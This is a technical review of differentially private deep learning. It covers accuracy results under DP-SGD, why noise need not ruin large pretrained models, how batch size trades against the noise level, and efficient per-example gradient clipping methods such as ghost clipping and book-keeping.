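Accuracy when training from scratch at ε = 8 has improved little since 2022. The highest accuracy in Bao and Bindschaedler's 2025 survey, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, is 82.5%, which Klause and colleagues reached in 2022 by adding one more normalization layer to De and colleagues' recipe.

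Accuracy has improved more at small ε. The method in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reached 64.4% at ε = 1, about 4 points above the wavelet features. Bao and Bindschaedler list 72.3% at ε = 1 for a network first trained on images generated by random processes. Its only real photographs were the private ones, so one can reasonably count this as training without public data.

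The 88.2% at ε = 4 comes from Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. Their method adds randomness to the network's predicted probabilities instead of its gradients. It protects the images but treats the labels as public, which is a weaker guarantee than DP-SGD gives. The proof bounds what the randomized probabilities reveal, but computing the gradients uses the image again, so post-processing alone doesn't seem to extend the guarantee to the trained weights.

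With public pretraining, accuracy on CIFAR-10 has little room left to improve. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports 97.0% at ε = 8, compared with 99.5% without privacy. The method converts the private images to features with a public encoder, generates private synthetic features and trains a small network on those. De and colleagues note that a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet had already reached 96.7% at ε = 1 in 2022, so the gain is small.

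The highest accuracy in Bao and Bindschaedler's survey for private training on ImageNet from scratch is 39.2%, which Sander and colleagues reached at ε = 8. Shanmugam and colleagues instead credit the best result to DiSK, which filters noise out of the gradients over successive steps. It is therefore unclear which result is best, but networks trained privately without public data are still far less accurate than pretrained ones.

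Many claimed improvements also need checking. Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the original results of all 11 recent techniques they tested for private image classification, but only seven achieved the full claimed gains with other datasets or networks. DP-SGD's noise makes accuracy vary from run to run, so one lucky run can be mistaken for a new record. A large gain can also mislead if the baseline is weak. Shanmugam and colleagues report a 20.9% improvement over DP-SGD on a large network, but their best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 4 is 50.3%, well below the 73.5% from 2022.

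### Medical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are convenient tests, but their photographs of subjects such as ships and cats rarely need privacy protection. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore repeated De and colleagues' sequence of changes on chest X-rays and on EyePACS, a set of 35,126 retinal photographs for detecting eye disease in diabetics. They measured the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking of patients.

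Normalization helped on both retinal images and chest X-rays, but the other changes gave mixed results. For a small network on wavelet features at ε = 3, they raised the AUC only from 66.4% to 66.7% on retinal images and by a little over one point on chest X-rays. Averaging over altered copies lowered the AUC on retinal images. Even on CIFAR-10, the same changes added less than a point to this model's accuracy, compared with 13.4 points for De and colleagues' deep network. These changes may therefore help mainly when a network has to learn its own features.

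Fixed features also worked well on the retinal images. At ε = 8, the small network on wavelet features reached 67.4% accuracy, while a wide residual network trained from scratch reached 57.7%. This comparison overstates the advantage of fixed features, because the residual network reached only 62.0% without privacy and had evidently not trained well.

Pretraining on ImageNet helped far more, even though retinal images look nothing like ImageNet's photos of everyday objects. Fine-tuning all layers of the residual network privately gave 80.8% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 83.6% without privacy. The best non-private model on this dataset reaches 95.1%, so DP-SGD accounts for less than 3 points of the 14.3-point gap, and the rest comes from the choice of network and training setup.

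## How noise depends on model size and batch size

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so many researchers expected it to fail on large models. Li, Tramèr and colleagues describe this as the conventional wisdom in 2021, when they began fine-tuning language models privately. The expectation came from comparing the length of the noise vector with the length of the gradient.

### The argument against large models

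For a model with p parameters, the argument runs as follows:

1. The noise vector has p independent entries, each with standard deviation σC. Their squares add up to about pσ²C², so the vector has a length of about σC√p.
2. Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, so the sum over a batch of B examples has a length of at most BC.
3. The σ required for a given ε doesn't depend on p. As the model grows, the noise gets longer while the limit on the gradient stays the same.
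4. Once the noise is much longer than the gradient, each update is almost entirely random and the model can't learn.

Dividing both lengths by BC gives σ√p/B, the ratio of the noise to the longest possible average gradient. The table shows this ratio for the 2016 MNIST network, with its gradient treated as a single vector, and for BERT-Large, a transformer that Google released in 2018.

| Network | p | σ | B | σ√p/B |
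|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network (2016) | 71,000 | 4 | 600 | 1.8 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 1 | 256 | 72 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 1 | 32,768 | 0.56 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 1 | 2 million | 0.009 |

The ratios in the BERT-Large rows fall because the batch grows while σ stays at 1. On a fixed dataset, a larger batch raises the sampling rate and therefore ε, so the low ratios require either a very large dataset or a weaker privacy guarantee.

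The real ratio is worse than the one in the table, because gradients from different examples partly cancel, which makes their average shorter than C. If the 600 clipped gradients in an MNIST batch pointed in unrelated directions, their average would be about C/√600, or 0.04C, long, and the noise would be more than 40 times as long. Yet this network reached 95% accuracy with σ = 4 and batches of 600, so the fourth step of the argument was doubtful from the start.

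### What the lower bound proves

A theorem seemed to support the argument. Bassily and colleagues proved that for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm, there is a dataset of n records and a convex loss on which, with probability at least 1/3, the algorithm's total loss exceeds the best possible total by at least a constant times

min(n, √p/ε)

The bound assumes that δ is much smaller than 1/n, each record's gradient has norm at most 1, and the parameters lie within a ball of radius 1. Their noisy gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of this bound.

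The proof uses a simple problem. Each record is a list of p entries, each either +1/√p or −1/√p, and the loss is the negative inner product of the record with the parameter vector θ. The best θ points in the direction of the sum of the records, so an algorithm needs all p column totals to find it. In the hard datasets, no column helps to predict another. This is like the hospital's noisy count, except that the hospital must publish p unrelated counts at once, all equally important.

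"Worst case" means that for every algorithm, some dataset is this bad. The theorem doesn't imply that a typical dataset or any particular language task is. The bound is also less forbidding than it sounds at moderate sizes. With 60,000 records, ε = 3 and 340 million parameters, √p/ε is about 6,100, or 0.1 per record, on a loss that ranges from −1 to 1. The unstated constant could change that number considerably.

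The theorem's worst-case bound still holds if we allow non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, because the wider class of problems includes the convex ones. Large models can do better than the bound only if their training problems are easier than the worst case.

### Larger pretrained models did better

Li, Tramèr and colleagues tested the prediction. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 and three models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which are trained to fill in missing words. Within each family, they tuned the settings on the smallest model and reused them for the others, so the comparison did not favor large models. The table gives some of their results at ε = 3. QNLI is another sentence-classification dataset. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

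| Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| QNLI accuracy, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| SST-2 accuracy, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large | 86.1% | 90.7% |
| Persona-Chat perplexity, GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium | 24.6 | 20.7 |

In every row, the larger model did better than the smaller one, even though it has nearly three times as many parameters and its noise vector is therefore about 1.7 times as long at the same σ and B.

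This doesn't show that extra parameters are harmless, because the larger models were also better before private training began. The dialogue results help to separate the two effects. Without privacy, the smaller model had a perplexity of 18.5 and the larger one 15.4. Privacy raised both by about a third, so the larger model remained better.

Later comparisons mostly agree. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025), GPT-2 XL had lower perplexity than the much smaller GPT-2 under every private fine-tuning method except prefix-tuning. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that MNLI accuracy at ε = 5 rose with model size across three RoBERTa-type models, from 59.8% to 72.0% to 79.7%. However, the figures for the two larger models are well below those of Li, Tramèr and colleagues at a stricter ε, so the training setup was probably far from the best available.

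Evidence from newer and larger models is less favorable. *SynBench* (2025) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to generate synthetic text. Larger models generally produced more useful text without privacy, but not consistently with it, and on one dataset the smallest private model was best at every ε up to 4. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that raising σ hurt larger models more, and that Llama2-7B sometimes failed to converge. Its models came from three families (Pythia, Gemma and Llama 2), so size wasn't the only difference between them.

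All these models were pretrained on public data. McKenna and colleagues found that, for transformers trained from scratch, the best model size is much smaller with privacy than without it.

### Updating fewer parameters

A cleaner test uses the same pretrained model throughout and varies only how many parameters the private training updates. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a trained correction to some of the weight matrices, where each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Prefix-tuning also freezes the weights, and trains vectors that the model processes as if they came before the input.

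Li, Tramèr and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 using E2E, the restaurant-description dataset. They scored the generated descriptions with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text from 0 to 100.

| Method | Parameters updated | BLEU at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 125 million | 63.2 |
| Prefix-tuning | about 10 million | 49.3 |
| LoRA | about 0.15 million | 63.4 |

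The number of updated parameters doesn't determine how well a privately fine-tuned model performs. LoRA's noise vector is about 29 times shorter than full fine-tuning's, but LoRA scored only 0.2 points higher. Prefix-tuning also has far less noise than full fine-tuning, yet it did much worse, although it came within a point of full fine-tuning when both were trained without privacy.

A software bug produced some of the earlier evidence for low-dimensional updates. Reparametrized gradient perturbation (RGP), which adds noise to low-rank versions of the gradients, seemed much better than full fine-tuning. Li, Tramèr and colleagues traced full fine-tuning's poor results to an error in how RGP's code handled mixed-precision arithmetic. Even with correct code, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base reached only 85.9% on SST-2 at ε = 8, compared with 91.6% for RGP. It reached 92.1% once they rephrased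 the task as filling in a missing word, so the phrasing of the task mattered more here than the number of dimensions.

A low-dimensional method can also look good because the methods it is compared with use small batches. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricted RoBERTa-base's updates to between 32 and 64 directions. At ε = 4, this reached 86.8% on MNLI, while the paper's full private fine-tuning reached 33.5%, about the same as guessing among three answers. But Li, Tramèr and colleagues had reached 82.5% by fully fine-tuning the same model at ε = 3. Zheng and colleagues used batches of only 32 for every method, which makes σ√p/B about 350σ for full fine-tuning and less than 0.3σ in 64 directions. Their result is good evidence that fewer dimensions help when batches are tiny.

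Finding the directions privately is also a problem. On SST-2, the method reached 93.2% accuracy at ε = 4, but finding the directions privately within the same total ε lowered accuracy to 78.9%. Using directions from IMDB, another set of movie reviews, gave 90.1%. The 93.2% result therefore depends on directions found without noise, and if those came from the private data, the stated ε doesn't cover them.

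*SynBench* suggests another reason for the mixed results. LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every ε on two datasets that showed no sign of having been in the model's pretraining data. It mostly did worse on two others that apparently had been, perhaps because full fine-tuning is better at reproducing memorized text. Four datasets are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds more widely, benchmarks built from old public datasets favor full fine-tuning, and LoRA may be the better choice for truly private data.

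### Why the length of the noise is misleading

The noise vector is long because it has many entries, but it is small in any single direction. For BERT-Large with σ = 1 and batches of 256, the vector's length is 72C, while its standard deviation along the gradient's direction is only C/256. Noise in the other directions does harm only if moving in those directions raises the loss.

A second-order approximation shows how much. Let g be the average gradient and s = σC/B the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter. Leaving clipping bias and batch sampling aside, one step changes the loss on average by about

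−η‖g‖² + (η²/2) · (gᵀHg + s² · tr H)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace, tr H, is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all p directions. The first term is the progress made by following the gradient. The noise averages to zero there, so it affects only the last term. If the loss curves equally in every direction, tr H is proportional to p and the dimension argument is right. But if the loss curves in only 1,000 directions and is flat in the rest, adding another million flat directions doesn't increase the damage from the noise.

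Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, a paper with the same first author as the 2021 experiments, turned a related idea into a theorem. For each k, take the k-dimensional subspace that captures the gradients best, and let G_k be the greatest length that any gradient has outside it. G₀ is then the ordinary limit on gradient length. Suppose that G_k ≤ G₀/kᶜ for some c. Up to constants, and for c above ½, the excess loss per record is at most

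G₀D · ( √(k ln(1/δ)) / (εn) + 1/kᶜ )

where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum. The first term is the old bound with k in place of p, and the second is the cost of gradients outside the k directions. Since k can take any value, one can choose it to balance the two terms. This gives

G₀D · ( √ln(1/δ) / (εn) )^(2c/(1+2c))

and p has disappeared. DP-SGD doesn't have to know the k directions, which appear only in the proof. A good pretrained model may also start close to the optimum, and a small D lowers the bound directly.

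The theorem requires the loss to be convex and the same subspaces to work for every setting of the parameters. The parameters must also be free to take any value, because within a bounded region the √p lower bound holds even for gradients of low rank. The proof also uses at least about n² steps, which would be billions, while the fine-tuning runs in the paper's experiments took between 200 and 2,000.

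### Testing the explanation

Li, Liu and colleagues first tried an artificial problem, estimating a private median in many dimensions with 10,000 records and ε = 2. When every dimension had the same weight in the loss, the error grew with the number of dimensions. When the weights fell as 1/√k or 1/k, the error stayed almost constant. By the paper's formula, G_k for these weights falls only as k^(−1/4) or k^(−1/2), respectively. This is too slow to meet the theorem's condition c > ½, so the condition seems stricter than necessary.

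They then fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a compact language model, on SST-2 at ε = 8. Accuracy was about 90%, against 92% without privacy. They recorded the average clipped gradient at each of 2,000 steps, found the main directions, and trained again with the gradient projected onto the top 100 of them. They still added noise to all 7 million parameters, and accuracy returned to its original level. This is the most direct evidence against the dimension argument, because the useful signal fitted into 100 directions and noise in millions of others did not prevent the model from learning it. The test isn't a private method, since they found the directions from gradients without noise.

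The evidence for the theorem's condition is weaker. The strength of the kth direction (its singular value) fell roughly as k^(−0.6), which Li, Liu and colleagues call rapid. But if that trend held for all 2,000 directions, the gradients would have about 45% of their typical length outside the top 100. For c above ½, the condition allows less than 10% of the maximum length there. Part of that 45% is probably random variation between batches, which the theorem excludes. Li, Liu and colleagues say the experiment is not a complete validation.

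*Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) used results on random matrices that show how much it helps for a gradient to be concentrated in a few components. If a weight matrix has m rows and n columns, and the noise on each entry has standard deviation s, a component of the gradient is detectable in a single noisy step when its singular value is above s · (mn)^(1/4). For a 768 × 768 matrix, a common size in RoBERTa-base, this threshold is about 28s, while the whole noise matrix has a length of 768s. A gradient concentrated in one component can therefore be up to 28 times shorter than the noise and still be detectable. Below the threshold, the step contains almost no usable information about the component's direction.

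Noise still hurt training when Dadsetan and Rudzicz fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and compared clipping alone with clipping plus noise, under four clipping rules. The noisy runs had a higher validation loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gaps were largest at step 50 or 100 and then narrowed, and with C = 10 the final losses were similar, so the noise mainly slowed training in these runs.

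Networks trained from scratch can also have gradients concentrated in a small fraction of their parameters. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* found that 10% of the parameters in its small image networks accounted for 86.4% of the squared length of the gradient. The paper proposes that freezing parameters helps if the squared gradient lost is smaller than the squared noise saved. Freezing the other 90% loses 13.6% of the squared gradient and saves 90% of the squared noise, so it should help once the noise is more than about 0.4 times as long as the gradient.

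But this criterion relies on length in the same way as the original argument. It also implies that making no update is better than full DP-SGD whenever the noise is longer than the gradient, yet the 2016 MNIST network trained successfully even though its noise was longer than its gradient throughout. The criterion may be useful for choosing between two sets of parameters, but it can't predict whether a model will learn.

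### The noise-batch ratio

For a fixed model, p is constant and the length argument works better. With C = 1, the noise on the average gradient then depends only on the noise-batch ratio, σ/B. Li, Tramèr and colleagues use an equivalent quantity, the effective noise multiplier:

σ_eff = σ/q = σN/B

This is the σ that would put the same noise on the average gradient if every step used the whole dataset. In the paper's GPT-2 runs on E2E, the signal-to-noise ratio over the first 30 steps was a good predictor of final text quality.

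Raising B divides the noise by a larger number, but it also raises q, so the same ε requires a larger σ. The table shows the net effect for the 2016 accounting example, where N = 60,000, T = 10,000 steps, and σ = 4 at B = 600. It varies B and adjusts σ to keep the total privacy loss the same, using the central limit approximation, in which that loss depends only on q²T · (exp(1/σ²) − 1).

| B | σ | σ/B | Passes through the data |
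|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 0.71 | 0.012 | 10 |
| 200 | 1.48 | 0.0074 | 33 |
| 600 | 4.0 | 0.0067 | 100 |
| 6,000 | 39 | 0.0066 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 394 | 0.0066 | 10,000 |

Increasing the batch size from 20 to 200 reduces the noise by 70%. Increasing it from 600 to 6,000 reduces the noise by less than 2% and requires ten times as much computation. The approximation underestimates the σ that small batches need, so the true improvement at the top of the table is larger.

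The two halves of the table differ because of the exponential. When σ is well above 1, exp(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so σ must rise in proportion to B and σ/B stays constant. When σ is below 1, the exponential grows so fast as σ falls that even a much smaller batch allows only a slightly smaller σ. The lower limit on σ that Ertan and van Dijk proved also barely changes when the batch is halved, so σ/B at that limit almost doubles.

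### Where larger batches stop helping

Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper gives the level at which the ratio settles. For small ε,

σ/B ≈ √(2T ln(1/δ)) / (εN)

Beyond this point, the noise no longer depends on the batch size, so only more data, a larger ε or fewer steps can reduce it. For example, with ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 steps, BERT-Large would need about 3.7 million records to bring the noise vector down to length C, even with the largest batches.

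McKenna and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns near B = N√(ε/T), which is about 580 in the 2016 example and agrees with the table. They also found that raising ε or adding data does little unless the batch grows too. In the table's setting, roughly doubling ε lowers σ by only about 14% at a batch size of 20, but by almost half at 600.

Even when σ/B no longer falls, a larger batch still reduces the variance that random sampling causes in the average gradient. In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) split the variance of the noisy gradient into a part from random sampling and a part from the added noise. They proved that as the number of steps grows without limit, the added-noise part stops depending on batch size, while the sampling part keeps falling as the batch grows. The benefit depends on the setup. In the 2016 MNIST example, random sampling contributes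 an error of length at most 0.04C, against 1.8C from the added noise, so removing the sampling error would change very little.

A larger batch can even reduce accuracy. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024) cites a 2023 ImageNet experiment in which accuracy fell noticeably as the batch grew, although the noise-batch ratio σ/B and the number of steps stayed constant. Very large batches can also lower accuracy in non-private training, and the paper recommends borrowing the remedies developed there. McKenna and colleagues, by contrast, thought large batches might help language models more than their results showed, because they trained only with batches of 1,024 and calculated the results for other sizes from σ/B. The ratio is therefore a good first guide, but two runs with the same ratio can differ in accuracy.

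All of this assumes a fixed number of steps. With a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch means fewer steps, so the learning rate has to rise to compensate. *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs with a very weak privacy guarantee (ε = 20). Accuracy rose from 61.6% with batches of 128 to 66.9% with batches of 1,024 when the learning rate grew in proportion. With the original learning rate, the larger batches gave only 47.2%.

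Tramèr and Boneh argued that raising the batch size and learning rate together should leave accuracy about the same. Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that this fails for small batches when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on E2E at ε = 3. Large batches with a high learning rate reached a BLEU score of about 62, and small batches with a low learning rate did considerably worse. Ordinary fine-tuning with Adam typically uses a small batch and a low learning rate, so anyone who used those settings for private training would have seen poor results and might have blamed the model's size.

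## The memory and time that per-example gradients cost

DP-SGD needs the length of every example's gradient, but ordinary training software computes only the batch's total gradient. Getting the separate gradients takes extra time and memory, especially with the large batches that work best for private training. Early implementations processed one example at a time, which made training up to 100 times slower. *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization* (Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath, 2020) cites one team whose training time rose from 12 minutes to 14 hours.

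### What backpropagation leaves out

Backpropagation runs a batch forward through the layers to get the loss, then computes gradients from the last layer back to the first. In a layer whose weight matrix W has p rows and d columns, example i has an input vector aᵢ and an output Waᵢ. The backward pass computes gᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The example's gradient for the weights is the matrix gᵢaᵢᵀ, in which each entry is one entry of gᵢ times one entry of aᵢ.

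Ordinary training needs only the sum of these matrices. If the input vectors form the rows of a matrix A and the error signals form the rows of G, the sum is GᵀA, which a GPU computes in one matrix multiplication. The sum has p·d entries regardless of batch size, and the GPU never stores the individual matrices.

Storing a separate gradient for each of the B examples in a batch takes B times as much memory as storing one gradient for the whole batch. GPT-2's embedding layer has 38.6 million weights, 768 for each of about 50,000 tokens. At four bytes per number, one example's gradient for this layer takes 154 MB, which agrees with the 1.5 GB that Li and colleagues give for ten examples in their 2021 work on fine-tuning. Storing per-example gradients for all 124 million of GPT-2's parameters would take about 510 GB for a batch of 1,024, while the graphics card in their memory tests had 24 GB.

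### Small groups in turn

With gradient accumulation, only one small group of examples needs its gradients in memory at a time, but small groups leave much of a GPU idle. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020) found that ordinary training got faster as batches grew from 16 to 128 examples, while training that processed each batch one example at a time did not.

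Gradient accumulation also fails when a single example's gradient is too large for the available memory. Opacus, Facebook's library for private training, stores per-example gradients, and Li and colleagues could not use it to train GPT-2-large on a 24 GB GPU even with one example at a time.

### Goodfellow's norm trick

Clipping needs only the length of a gradient, and for a fully connected layer the length is easy to find. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, pointed out that the squared entries of gᵢaᵢᵀ add up to

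‖gᵢaᵢᵀ‖² = ‖gᵢ‖² · ‖aᵢ‖²

For example, with g = (1, 2) and a = (3, 4), the gradient's entries are 3, 4, 6 and 8. Their squares add up to 125, which is the squared length of g (5) times the squared length of a (25). Adding the squared lengths of the gradients for all layers gives the squared length of the example's whole gradient.

For m examples and n layers of width p, the trick adds on the order of mnp operations to a backward pass that already takes about mnp². In a layer of width 768, it squares 1,536 numbers per example instead of 589,824. Goodfellow wanted the gradient lengths so that he could sample examples with large gradients more often, but he also noted that one could rescale each example's error signal and repeat only the final multiplication, GᵀA. With the right scale factors, this produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

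The formula holds only if each example uses the weights exactly once, but convolutional layers reuse their weights across an image, and transformers reuse theirs at every token.

### Two backward passes

Lee and Kifer extended the idea to convolutional, recurrent and attention layers. Clipping multiplies an example's gradient by

cᵢ = min(1, C/‖∇ℓᵢ‖)

Multiplying an example's loss by its clipping factor cᵢ scales its gradient by the same amount, so the method runs backpropagation twice. The first pass finds the length of each example's gradient, which determines cᵢ. The software can form the per-example gradients of one layer, record their lengths and discard them before moving to the next layer. The second pass is an ordinary batch computation on the reweighted loss Σ cᵢℓᵢ, and its result is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients.

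With batches of 128, the two-pass method was 54 to 94 times faster than processing examples one at a time. The largest speedup was on a small fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST. A 101-layer residual network with 256 × 256 images ran out of memory at a batch size of 48 with ordinary training, 36 with the two-pass method, and 18 with a method that computed all the per-example gradients at once.

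The speed advantage shrank as images grew, because the extra work per layer also grew. Lee and Kifer suggest that processing examples one at a time may be preferable for very high-resolution images. For transformers, the remaining problem is the size of individual layers. GPT-2's embedding alone still needs 154 MB per example.

### Compiled, vectorized code

Subramani and colleagues improved the software without changing the algorithm. They applied vectorization and just-in-time compilation using JAX, a numerical library from Google, and rebuilt parts of TensorFlow Privacy to use the same techniques. Vectorization turns code written for one example into code that handles the whole batch at once. Just-in-time compilation translates the program into instructions for the hardware it runs on, merging steps and reusing memory. The table gives their times per epoch for batches of 128. The LSTM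 is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time.

| Network | Parameters | Private, compiled | Private, best alternative | Non-private, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 26,010 | 0.53 s | 6.5 s | 0.42 s |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 605,226 | 7.3 s | 12 s | 1.7 s |
| LSTM, movie reviews | 1,081,002 | 8.2 s | 407 s | 3.6 s |

Vectorization and compilation both reduced training time. On the MNIST network, JAX took 1,530 seconds per epoch with neither, 24.6 with vectorization alone and 22.3 with compilation alone. Comparing against the 1,530-second run exaggerates the benefit, because JAX is unusually slow without the features it was designed around.

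Compilation makes per-example gradients faster to compute, but they still take up memory. On a 12 GB card, the largest batch for the CIFAR-10 network was 4,264 with privacy and 10,448 without. The gradients of 4,264 examples take 10.3 GB, which is most of the card's memory. The same calculation for the LSTM gives 10.8 GB. Subramani and colleagues did not test the method on very large models, where storage matters most, because they expected the noise to make those models useless.

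Compiling takes about ten times as long as running the code once, and compiled code needs arrays of fixed size. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, so an implementation has to pad them or divide them into groups of constant size.

### Ghost clipping

Li and colleagues extended Goodfellow's trick to sequences and called the result ghost clipping, because the per-example gradients never appear. In a transformer, an example with T tokens sends T input vectors through the same weight matrix. Let these be the rows of a, and let the T error signals be the rows of g. The example's gradient is the sum of T matrices, gᵀa. Its squared length is

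‖gᵀa‖² = Σᵣ Σₛ ( Σₖ aₖᵣ gₖₛ )²

= Σᵣ Σₛ Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼᵣ gⱼₛ aₖᵣ gₖₛ

= Σⱼ Σₖ ( Σᵣ aⱼᵣ aₖᵣ ) · ( Σₛ gⱼₛ gₖₛ )

= vec(aaᵀ) · vec(ggᵀ)

Here r runs over the d entries of an input, s over the p entries of an error signal, and j and k over the T positions. The second line expands the square, and the third changes the order of summation. The matrix aaᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs, and ggᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of error signals. Since vec(·) lists a matrix's entries as one vector, the last line multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results.

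Suppose that a sequence of two tokens has inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and error signals (1, 2) and (0, 1). The gradient has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), so its squared length is 11. The two tables of inner products are

aaᵀ = [1 1; 1 2] and ggᵀ = [5 2; 2 1]

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. Applying Goodfellow's formula to each token separately would give only 5 + 2 = 7, because it leaves out the two cross terms between the tokens. With T = 1 there are no cross terms, and the two formulas agree.

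In an embedding layer, the inputs only identify tokens, so an entry of aaᵀ is 1 where two positions contain the same token and 0 elsewhere. After computing the length of each example's gradient, ghost clipping uses Lee and Kifer's second backward pass to get the sum of the clipped gradients.

### When long sequences reverse the advantage

The two tables of inner products contain 2T² numbers per example, while the gradient contains p·d. The table below compares these counts for two layers of GPT-2. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the last two rows are for layers of the same size in a hypothetical model with a longer context.

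| Sequence length T | Ghost clipping, 2T² | Attention matrix, 768 × 768 | Embedding, 50,257 × 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 590,000 | 38.6 million |
| 512 | 524,000 | 590,000 | 38.6 million |
| 1,024 | 2.1 million | 590,000 | 38.6 million |
| 4,096 | 33.6 million | 590,000 | 38.6 million |
| 8,192 | 134 million | 590,000 | 38.6 million |

Ghost clipping saves memory as long as the sequence length T is below √(pd/2), which is 543 for the attention matrix and about 4,400 for the embedding. Li and colleagues say it reduces memory for the embedding by a factor of at least 22 within GPT-2's context length, but counting both T × T tables at 1,024 tokens gives a factor of 18.

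The time advantage ends at a smaller T. Computing the tables takes about T²(p + d) multiplications and forming the gradient takes Tpd, so the two are equal at T = pd/(p + d), which is 384 for the attention matrix. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* notes that data movement also favors forming the gradient once T is large enough.

A simple remedy is to choose the method for each layer. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) uses the ghost norm where 2T² is less than p·d and forms the per-example gradients elsewhere. In a convolutional network, T is the number of positions in a layer's output. For a 224 × 224 output, 2T² is about 5 billion, far more than the number of weights in any such layer. The method therefore forms the gradients in the early layers and uses the ghost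 norm in the later ones, which have smaller outputs and more channels.

### Measured memory and speed

Li and colleagues tested ghost clipping on artificial examples of 100 tokens. It used about a third of the memory that Opacus did and allowed batches almost as large as non-private training. It could train GPT-2-large, which neither Opacus nor a compiled JAX version could. It processed about 10% more examples per second than Lee and Kifer's method on that model, but was only slightly faster than Opacus on smaller ones. The 100-token length helps ghost clipping because 2T² is then about a thirtieth of the size of the attention gradient.

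The second backward pass is the main remaining overhead, and a method called book-keeping avoids it. As *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024) describes, the method keeps the error signals from the first pass, scales each example's signals by cᵢ, and computes the clipped sum directly from them. This is essentially the final step that Goodfellow suggested in 2015.

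*Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) compares the methods on RoBERTa-large and the SST-2 reviews.

| Method | Largest batch | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private training | 51 | 114 |
| Book-keeping | 41 | 86 |
| Ghost clipping | 48 | 64 |
| Opacus | 16 | 50 |

Book-keeping runs at about three-quarters of the non-private speed, while ghost clipping runs at a little over half. The largest batch book-keeping can fit is smaller than ghost clipping's, probably because it has to store the error signals. *FlashDP* (2025) argues that such methods still aren't designed around how GPUs access memory, and aims to make that access more efficient in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

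### Embeddings used twice

Ghost clipping adds up squared lengths layer by layer, which assumes that no two layers share weights. GPT-2 breaks this assumption because it uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token. The matrix's gradient is the sum of an input part and an output part, and its squared length is

‖g_in + g_out‖² = ‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖² + 2⟨g_in, g_out⟩

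Leaving out the last term can weaken the privacy guarantee. If the two parts are equal, the true length is √2 times the computed one. A clipped gradient can then be as long as 1.41C, so the noise is too small for the stated ε.

El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, 2026) computed the missing term by forming the gradients. Training DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, then took 877 minutes, compared with 110 minutes using ordinary per-example clipping. They recommend giving the two layers separate matrices instead. With that change, ghost clipping reduced peak memory from 14.3 to 4.7 GB on DistilGPT2 and from 19.0 to 6.8 GB on GPT-2.

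El Mais and colleagues know of no way to compute the missing term without forming the gradients, but the regrouping behind ghost clipping provides one:

⟨g_in, g_out⟩ = Σⱼ Σₖ uₖ(xⱼ) · (eⱼ · hₖ)

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, eⱼ is the error signal at its embedding, hₖ is the output layer's input vector at position k, and uₖ(xⱼ) is the error signal for the score of token xⱼ at position k. Backpropagation already computes all of these, so the term needs only two more T × T tables.

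*DPFormer* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had also given an exact formula for shared embeddings, in models that recommend products or films. The formula looks up only the rows of the output gradient for items in the sequence. The method allowed batches up to 450 times as large as ghost clipping did. That factor wouldn't apply to language models, because the paper's ghost-clipping baseline treated the whole catalogue of items as one long sequence. The formula also uses each example's full output gradient, which for GPT-2 would again take 154 MB.

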